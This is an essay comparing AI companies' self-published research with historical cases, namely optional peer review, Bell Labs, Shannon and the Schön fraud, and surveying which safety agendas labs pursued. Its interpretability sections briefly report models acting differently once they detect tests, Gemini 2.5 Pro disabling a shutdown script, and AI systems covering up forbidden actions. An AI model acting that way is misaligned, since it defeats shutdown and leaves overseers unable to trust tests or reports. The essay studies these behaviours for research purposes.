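Anthropic's signed commentaries resemble a plan that the English scholar William Whewell proposed to the Royal Society of London in 1831. Two of the society's Fellows would write a signed report on each paper submitted to its *Philosophical Transactions*, and the society would print the report in another journal. The first two referees, Whewell and the mathematician John Lubbock, disagreed so strongly that they struggled to write a report both would sign. The society soon stopped printing reports and used them privately to decide what to publish. According to *Peer Review* (Baldwin, 2020), a short history of the practice, this was the beginning of modern refereeing. Refereeing remained optional for journals for more than a century afterwards.

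### When refereeing was optional

In 1936, Albert Einstein and Nathan Rosen sent *Physical Review* a paper arguing that gravitational waves do not exist. The editor replied with a critical report by an anonymous referee. Einstein withdrew the paper, protesting that he and Rosen had "not authorized you to show it to specialists". *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) explains his reaction. Einstein was used to German journals, where editors such as Max Planck chose the papers themselves, and *Physical Review* had not sent his previous submission to a referee. The journal did not referee every paper until the 1960s. The referee was right, and Einstein reversed the paper's conclusion before publishing it elsewhere.

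*Nature* did not systematically use outside referees until 1973, Baldwin says in The Scholarly Kitchen's interview *The Rise of Peer Review* (2018). Journals did not lose standing for going without them.

After the Second World War, journal editors faced more papers than they could read. The editorial board of *Science* refereed submissions itself until the 1950s, when its members complained about the workload and began sending papers to outside referees. The volume of papers explains why journals used more referees, but not why scientists came to distrust unrefereed work.

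Baldwin traces the distrust to arguments about public money. By 1953, US government spending on science was 25 times its prewar level. During the economic crisis of the 1970s, members of Congress attacked the National Science Foundation for funding frivolous projects, and one of them, John Conlan, demanded the referees' reports and names. At hearings in July 1975, scientists defended expert review as essential, and one witness called it "an integral feature of 'the scientific method'". The foundation agreed to give referees' opinions more weight but kept their names secret, and the critics gained little additional control over its grants.

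In the same period, Americans began to call refereeing "peer review", a term that had mostly referred to medical and grant committees. The term implied that only an author's fellow experts were qualified to judge. The norm of peer review then spread abroad. In 1989, the editors of the British journal *The Lancet* complained that Americans were asking "far too much" of peer review, but they began using more referees because they feared losing American authors and readers.

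This account fits the timing well, but the hearings were about grants, and it is harder to show how much they changed what scientists expected of journals.

A lab that publishes without outside referees is doing what many respected journals did within living memory. But those journals had editors who could reject a paper, and most authors did not work for them, whereas a company that posts its own research is both the author's employer and the publisher. A closer precedent comes from the eighteenth century, when members of learned societies vetted one another's papers, mainly to protect the society's reputation, and a member in good standing could expect easy approval.

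### House journals and technical reports

Like AI labs, the big industrial laboratories of the twentieth century published their own research, but they also sent much of it to outside journals. Bell Labs was the research arm of AT&T, which ran almost the entire US telephone system. Its house journal, the *Bell System Technical Journal*, first appeared in 1922. IBM Research, Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and RAND, a nonprofit that at first worked mainly for the US Air Force, also had their own publications.

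| Organization | Its own publications | A well-known result in an outside journal |
|---|---|---|
| Bell Labs | *Bell System Technical Journal*; numbered reports | The transistor, *Physical Review*, 1948 |
| IBM Research | *IBM Journal of Research and Development*, from 1957; research reports | Edgar Codd's relational model for databases, *Communications of the ACM*, 1970 |
| RAND | Research memoranda and other numbered series | Paul Baran's design for a network that could survive an attack, an IEEE journal, 1964 |
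| Xerox PARC | Numbered technical reports | Ethernet, *Communications of the ACM*, 1976 |

Researchers often wrote an internal report first and a journal paper later. Codd described the relational model in an IBM report in 1969, a year before his famous paper. Companies also used reports in their own published books. *A History of Computing Research at Bell Laboratories (1937-1975)* (Holbrook and Brown, 1982), Bell's Computing Science Technical Report No. 99, served as the draft for a chapter in the company's published history.

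The employer could hold a paper back for reasons other than mistakes. Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for about six months while it prepared its patents, and RAND had military secrets to protect. Internal review could also be demanding. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, recalled that the company's review was once much stricter than anything at a university, according to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

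### Shannon's theory of communication

*A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) is the best case for trusting a company journal. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published it in the *Bell System Technical Journal*. The paper founded information theory, the mathematics of storing and sending messages.

Shannon ignored what a message means and treated it as a choice from a set of possible messages. The harder the choice is to predict, the more information it carries. If a coin lands heads with probability p and tails with probability q, one toss carries

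H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q

bits of information. A fair coin gives 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time gives about 0.88 bits, because its result is easier to guess.

Shannon also proved that every communication channel has a capacity, a rate below which the right code can make errors as rare as anyone likes. For example, a line that randomly flips one bit in ten can reliably carry about 0.53 bits of information for every bit sent. Engineers had thought that getting rid of errors took a stronger signal or more and more repetition, which would eventually leave no room for new messages.

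Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, gives a small example of how a code can beat repetition. Choosing among four messages takes two bits. Sending those two bits three times takes six, and the receiver can then correct any single error. These codewords do the same with five:

A = 00000, B = 00111, C = 11100, D = 11011

Any two of them differ in at least three places. If B arrives as 10111, it differs from B in one place and from the others in at least two, so the receiver can tell which was meant.

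It is unclear how the journal vetted Shannon's paper. Bell Labs now describes the journal's articles from 1922 onward as peer-reviewed, but does not say who reviewed them. Shannon's colleagues do not seem to have checked the work much. He developed the theory mostly alone, sometimes at home at night. In 1947 he asked Brockway McMillan, a mathematician with the office next door, to help prove a theorem, but McMillan could not work out what the theorem was. Shannon had already done well in outside review in 1938, when a reviewer for the American Institute of Electrical Engineers rated his paper on switching circuits "outstanding" for originality.

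The theory spread quickly among specialists. A month after the first part appeared, an engineer at another company asked Shannon for half a dozen copies. By November, two papers had used the theory to study pulse code modulation, a way of sending speech as digits, and another five important papers soon followed. Jimmy Soni and Rob Goodman give these counts in *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of their biography of Shannon. Some of the early work came from inside Bell Labs. Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented* mentions a key paper on digital communication that Shannon wrote with his colleagues John Pierce and Barney Oliver.

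Researchers outside Bell Labs also soon took up Shannon's work. *The Theory of Information* (1950), which appears from its number to be a RAND memorandum, called Shannon's paper "classical" two years after it was published. It also warned that some of its own proofs were informal, which was unavoidable given the state of the theory. In the spring of 1951, Robert Fano began teaching a graduate course on information theory at MIT.

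Shannon also had good publicity. Warren Weaver, who directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, explained the theory in *Scientific American* in 1949. The University of Illinois Press published Shannon's paper and Weaver's explanation as a book the same year. Two university administrators had their own reasons to promote it, since one wanted the university to buy a computer and the other wanted to build up communication studies. The book sold 6,000 copies in four years.

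But Joseph Doob, one of the country's leading experts on probability, wrote in a 1949 review of Shannon's work that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable". The proofs did have gaps. Shannon had warned readers that he was taking "occasional liberties" with the mathematics, which he thought were justified in all practical cases.

Other people filled the gaps. *The Basic Theorems of Information Theory* (McMillan, 1953) explained and partly criticized the theory for statisticians. According to MacTutor's *A I Khinchin on Information Theory*, the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin credited McMillan with the first precise definitions of the theory's main concepts and with extending a central result to many more kinds of message source. *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory* (Feinstein, 1954), an MIT thesis, proved a sharper theorem about noisy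 channels. Engineers had no convincing demonstration until 1968, when NASA launched the spacecraft Pioneer 9 with a digital code that let Earth receive its signals from 40% farther away.

The information theorist Sergio Verdú later judged that essentially everything Shannon claimed was true. Soni and Goodman quote him in another chapter, *Mathematical Intentions, Honorable and Otherwise*, and suggest that a fully worked-out paper would have been much longer, appeared later, and probably had less influence. A referee like Doob might well have insisted that Shannon work out the details before publishing.

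Shannon's theory gained its authority because mathematicians could check and repair the argument using only the published paper, and engineers could build on it. Bell Labs' name and its journal's wide circulation surely helped Shannon find readers, but they cannot explain why the paper lasted, because the same journal published many papers on technologies that are now obsolete.

Outside engineering, information theory became more popular than the evidence justified. Psychologists, economists, biologists and linguists all tried to apply it. In 1956, Shannon complained that it had become "something of a scientific bandwagon". His former colleague David Slepian wrote decades later that most of these efforts had produced only illusory results.

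### The Schön fraud

Half a century after Shannon's paper, Bell Labs belonged to Lucent, an equipment company that AT&T had spun off in 1996. Between about 2000 and 2002, Bell Labs researchers reported making organic materials behave as superconductors, lasers and single-molecule transistors. Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist, had made nearly all the measurements and written the papers, many of which appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and other leading peer-reviewed journals.

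Schön's method was to coat a crystal with a thin insulating layer of aluminum oxide and apply a voltage, which drew electric charge to the crystal's surface. Physicists estimated that the layer would have to withstand up to 80 million volts per centimeter for superconductivity. In a preprint that other groups studied closely, Schön reported that his layers withstood 23 million on average. Arthur Ramirez of Los Alamos National Laboratory, who according to Weiss in *Science News* had built a research program on the results, was among those who reached only about 15 million.

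These failures frustrated other researchers but didn't prove Schön's results wrong, because the technique might have been very hard to master. Schön also coated the crystals with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany, which may have been unusually good.

Physicists exposed Schön when they noticed similarities between graphs in two *Science* papers and one in *Nature*, according to *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct* (Durrani, 2002). Bell Labs managers had heard about problems with his work the previous autumn but blamed sloppy record-keeping. In May 2002, they appointed a committee under Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University.

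*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) examined 24 allegations against Schön and found misconduct in 16. One graph showed the electrical resistance of a plastic at different levels of charge. Two of its curves showed the same data, with one multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Part of another curve came from an equation instead of measurements, and Schön told the committee, "I felt that a smoother curve would look much better."

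None of Schön's colleagues had witnessed the most important results. The committee could not test the claims directly because he had deleted almost all the raw data, no working devices remained, and the machine in Konstanz no longer produced layers as good. It found much of its evidence in data files embedded in early drafts, which Bell Labs supplied. Bell Labs fired Schön, who still insisted that he had seen the effects, and *Science* retracted eight papers that October, according to EBSCO.

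The committee cleared Schön's coauthors of misconduct but asked whether Bertram Batlogg, the distinguished senior physicist among them, should have demanded stronger proof of such extraordinary results. Batlogg admitted to reporters that his requests for more data had not been enough. His reputation and Bell Labs' may have reassured people who would have questioned an unknown group, though nobody tested this.

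The case also shows that referees can't be relied on to catch fraud. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, said they have to assume that authors are acting in good faith, and that screening every paper for fraud would badly damage science. Bell Labs had to write to eight journals about compromised papers, so the failure went beyond one careless editor. Because outside review had not been enough, the company then tried to strengthen its own by making its scientists post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to criticize.

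### How far the comparison with AI labs goes

AT&T funded Bell Labs with money from telephone customers, who had few alternatives, so it could publish a theory that any engineer could use without much risk of losing business. AI companies need investors' money and compete with one another for customers, so publishing a useful method can cost them more. Lucent, which also had competitors, is a closer match to AI companies than AT&T is.

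Commercial pressure alone is too simple an explanation for the fraud. Physicists had just learned of another misconduct case at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which is funded by the US government. The physicist Philip Anderson blamed careerism, which also exists outside companies.

Bell's mathematicians were unusually free to choose their own problems. When Pierce told Shannon that he should write up an idea, Shannon reportedly answered, "What does 'should' mean?" But they were not free to publish everything. Shannon's 1945 report on cryptography was classified, and the company journal published a declassified version only in 1949, according to the biographical article *Claude Shannon*. Bell's delay over the transistor also looks a little like Google DeepMind's six-month wait for "strategic" papers. But Bell had less to hide once it had applied for its patents. AI companies protect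 their best models largely by keeping the weights and training methods secret, so they would still have that reason for silence after filing a patent application.

The comparison works best for research that outsiders can check completely. *Toy Models of Superposition* was like Shannon's paper because anyone could rebuild its small networks. Research on Claude is more like Schön's devices, though rivals could at least try to build those. If an outsider fails to find Anthropic's result in an open-weight model, Anthropic can always reply that Claude is different. Schön's machine in Konstanz provided a similar excuse for failed replications. Such excuses would make fraud or an honest mistake at an AI company harder for outsiders to find, though they do not make fraud likely.

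A company can store an AI model's weights and run exactly the same model years later, whereas Schön's devices had vanished. An outside committee could therefore repeat the original experiment if the company let it in, but it might have no power to insist. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* explains that federal rules on research misconduct did not apply to work without federal funding, and that Beasley's committee, which Bell Labs itself had set up, used them only as a guide.

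Bell Labs also had less at stake in what Shannon found. His theorems set limits for every communication channel, not only AT&T's, and any mathematician could check them without AT&T's permission. When Anthropic studies whether Claude deceives people, it is investigating a product it sells. An alarming answer could put off customers or attract regulators, and the company decides which internal evidence to release.

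## Which research agendas did this route favor?

Most of the safety research that AI companies publish concerns models before release, especially training them to behave well and testing them. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Each had at least one author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six leading US universities. The researchers' main database contained nothing by Anthropic, so they added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

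One study used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a model to sort each paper into one of eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment (making models act as people intend), interpretability, ethics and bias, privacy and security, policy, the safety of AI agents, and risks after deployment.

Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company received half the paper and half its citations. The totals for all generative AI research, not only safety, were:

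| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

After controlling for topic, Strauss and colleagues still estimated that a company paper's odds of being among the most-cited 1% were about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

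In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities, although only DeepMind had also written more papers. The companies' lead came mainly from work on alignment and testing rather than from the well-known field of interpretability. Research on ethics and bias, such as unfair decisions in hiring or medical triage, was much more prominent at universities.

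### Harms after release

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for eight subjects that matter once people use a product, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. The companies had 9 papers on medicine and 8 on misinformation, while the universities had 53 on each. Together they had 22 papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behavior, none of which dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

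A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The small gap between 4% and 6% suggests that self-publication did not cause the neglect, because university researchers, who rely mainly on conferences and journals, neglected these subjects almost as much.

Companies did study some of the problems that users face. They wrote 24 papers on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, which also make a product harder to sell. Universities wrote 28, but the topic made up about twice as large a share of the companies' output. The companies' 9 medical papers had 1,239 citations and the universities' 53 had 880, so a lack of interested readers does not explain the gaps in the companies' research.

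Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and the influence of people who worry about AI causing a catastrophe for humanity. A company's records of conversations could reveal bias or manipulation and expose it to lawsuits, so it has little reason to publish studies of them. Outside researchers have more reason to study those records but cannot get them. This would explain why companies and outside researchers both published so little.

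The neglect looks less complete on Anthropic's *Research* page, which in December 2026 listed 30 posts by the company's Societal Impacts team and 28 by its Economics team, compared with 35 on interpretability and 50 on alignment. But a post about how people use Claude at work may have little to do with harm. Strauss and colleagues also pointed out that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations with Claude, covered people who used Anthropic's app but not businesses that build Claude into their own products.

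In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) used a much smaller sample of 80 papers, which Arthur Conmy thought underrepresented DeepMind. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and saw little company research, and weak incentives to do more, in three areas: designing AI systems to be safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs about their behavior; preventing harm when AI systems interact; and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them.

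Model organisms soon became more popular with the labs than this forecast implied. In one Anthropic study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to find it. Researchers now commonly use such models to test interpretability tools.

Because there are only 80 papers, the results also depend on what counts as a paper, which is hard to decide for *Circuits Updates*. In October 2026, Anthropic published an issue containing only a few paragraphs on an improved version of the Jacobian lens. Counting that issue as a paper gives it the same weight as *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but leaving it out omits a project with published code and an online demonstration.

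### What suits a lab post

A company's website works especially well for research that readers can see in action on a model they already know. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported finding representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that affected what the model wrote. The next month, Anthropic released an interactive tool for examining attention heads. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suit this format, since anyone can read the explanations they produce.

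Other kinds of safety research have less to show on a web page, or less to offer the company that pays for it:

| Agenda | What a lab post can show | Value to the company | Another reason for its success or decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | A chatbot that follows instructions better | Central to its products | Also did well at conferences |
| Testing and evaluation | What a new model can do, and how it fails | Needed before a release | Every new model needs testing |
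| Interpretability | Features to explore, and changes in Claude's behavior | Small at first, but now useful in audits | Grants, training programs and many interested students |
| Harms of deployed systems | Little, unless the company releases private records | Negative, if it brings lawsuits | Universities lack the data |
| Agent foundations | Definitions and proofs about idealized agents | None in the near term | Some of its pioneers lost hope |
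| Linguistic analysis | What a model has learned about grammar | Slight, apart from probes | Probing flourished before the labs' threads on language models |

Agent foundations is the mostly mathematical study of what it means for an agent to have goals, make decisions and reason about itself. The main organization working on it was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which, like the AI labs, published much of its work on its own website and on forums. Agent foundations still did not become popular, so skipping peer review was clearly not enough. MIRI had no famous model on which to demonstrate its ideas, and its researchers grew pessimistic. According to a commenter who still favors this kind of work, MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and several others no longer think they can plausibly reach a fundamental understanding of intelligence.

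The timing also makes it hard to blame lab posts for the decline of linguistic analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey mostly by academics, dates the best years of probing to between 2016 and 2019, and Anthropic's thread began in 2021. The thread may have drawn students toward other questions, but the older methods were useful enough to return. DeepMind's interpretability team now recommends probes as monitors for AI systems because they need little computation, though these probes are used to detect deception or harmful requests more often than to study grammar.

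### DeepMind changes direction

In December 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) wrote that they would work directly on problems that could determine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) turns out well. They would measure progress with "proxy tasks", tests on current models that stand in for a goal involving future models.

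The team was disappointed with the ambitious approach's progress, including its own work on sparse autoencoders. It felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether autoencoders could make any activation understandable, because it had been improving reconstruction scores that were hard to interpret. Meanwhile, models had started to scheme, cheat and recognize tests, so researchers could now study behavior that had once been hypothetical. Most existing techniques worked poorly on this behavior, which often involved large models and long chains of reasoning.

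One of the team's main examples came from Anthropic's alignment tests, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at detecting tests. When researchers led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector that represented this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better.

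In another example, DeepMind researchers investigated a model's behavior without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown did, it always complied.

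Nanda and colleagues thought that most additional researchers would achieve more with their approach than with ambitious research, though they did not call ambitious research useless. They invited people in industry and academia to join them. The day after they posted the article, Nanda presented it to outside researchers in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Some readers thought this was the wrong lesson. One commenter argued that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues had anticipated this objection and acknowledged that their own team disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do. They expected researchers to do plenty of it anyway, since many find it the most appealing.

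Another commenter, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed its years of dominance partly on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah. The commenter gave no evidence about why researchers had chosen the subject, and many could have had the same hopes for it without admiring Olah.

### Did outsiders follow?

DeepMind's vocabulary spread quickly. In February 2026, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* treated the pragmatic approach as one of the main alternatives to its own. Two months later, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* described mechanistic interpretability as split into an "ambitious" camp and a "pragmatic" one. By November, Barez and colleagues had listed these as the first two of six research orientations in their survey and defined the pragmatic one in terms of proxy tasks. Naomi Saphra, who had criticized the newer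 field's insularity in 2024, co-wrote the survey.

It is less clear that the announcement changed what outsiders worked on. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of "actionable" mechanistic interpretability, appeared in January 2026, a month after DeepMind's post. It has more than 300 references, so work on it probably began before the announcement. DeepMind's team also said that several academics and safety researchers had reached similar conclusions first. The team may have named and publicized a change that was already happening.

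Others resisted the pragmatic view. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply posted on the same forum four days after DeepMind's post, received slightly more votes. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum user who had been seeing the pragmatic view more often warned that it rewards methods for beating simpler tools on a test, even if nobody understands the model better.

The strongest challenge came from Goodfire, where Cammarata returned to InceptionV1, the image network from the original Circuits thread, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata and others had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, and such findings had helped persuade them that networks store features in superposition. In a version of the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.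 Cammarata now blames the original confusion on flaws in the network and weak tools, and thinks researchers can study neurons directly, even in very large language models.

If that is right, part of the field spent years building autoencoders to untangle something that was not very tangled. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. It is also a lab post from a company that sells interpretability research, so this way of publishing can also help a lab challenge an agenda that earlier lab posts made popular. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

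### Anthropic's new priorities

Anthropic continued with the ambitious agenda longer than DeepMind did. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts work together. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studying how models think at other levels of detail.

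Lindsey's main reason is that the company needs the help. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking". Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable as models reason more without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

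These are good reasons for a company to change its priorities, but they apply less to a university group that cannot inspect Claude and has no incidents to investigate. Such a group could still test monitoring methods on open-weight models. Anthropic's update is too recent to have influenced much outside research, but Anthropic and DeepMind seem to have already influenced each other. The change was not sudden, since Lindsey's team had supplied DeepMind with its leading example of pragmatic work a year earlier and had commented on a draft of the announcement.

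### Grants, training and jobs

Publishing on a website is only one possible reason interpretability became popular. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, says the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Over the same period, charities linked to effective altruism funded research, and training programs such as MATS gave newcomers a mentor and a project. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* connects the field closely with both effective altruism and Anthropic. Grants and mentors could have attracted many of these researchers even if Anthropic had published everything at NeurIPS.

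But the programs and the posts are hard to separate, because people often join a program after reading the posts, and their projects may then become posts. The work on averaged activations, which Anthropic published in *Circuits Updates* in June 2026, came from its fellowship program. The improved Jacobian lens in the October issue was also a fellowship project, with Lindsey as a co-author. Anthropic selects the fellows, gives them tools and publishes the results, so it can influence what newcomers study without persuading the rest of the field.

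Hiring has a similar effect, though the labs do not hire only people who agree with them. Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels led the 2025 study that found autoencoders less useful than simpler probes. Engels then helped write DeepMind's announcement, and by May 2026 Kantamneni was at Anthropic, where he was a lead author on the paper about natural language autoencoders. The labs had hired two of the most effective critics of a method both had promoted. That probably improved the labs' research, but it also left fewer critics outside the labs.

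The simplest explanation for interpretability's influence may be that the research was scientifically promising. Even after DeepMind's team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models, it credited interpretability with discovering that models plan ahead and with helping to explain deception and blackmail. Academic researchers tested induction heads and superposition for years and still found them worth studying. Barez and colleagues use induction heads as a case study in three chapters.

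Conferences favored many of the same agendas. OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions appeared at NeurIPS and had 13,000 citations. Strauss and colleagues' data left it out, but including it would have raised their citation total for OpenAI by almost three-quarters. Two earlier papers on learning from human feedback, both with OpenAI authors, had also appeared at NeurIPS. NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML accepted autoencoder papers, and a peer-reviewed journal published Sharkey and colleagues' research program. Reviewers therefore did not block most of what the labs promoted, and might have favored it even without the labs' websites.

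But conferences did not stop companies from neglecting ethics and bias. Universities kept publishing on these subjects, while companies increasingly treated bias as part of a model's personality, to be adjusted before release, according to Strauss and colleagues. A company that sees bias this way will study how to train a better model, and has less reason to check whether its product treats job applicants or patients unfairly. Those harms would go unstudied whether the company published its training research at NeurIPS or on its own website.
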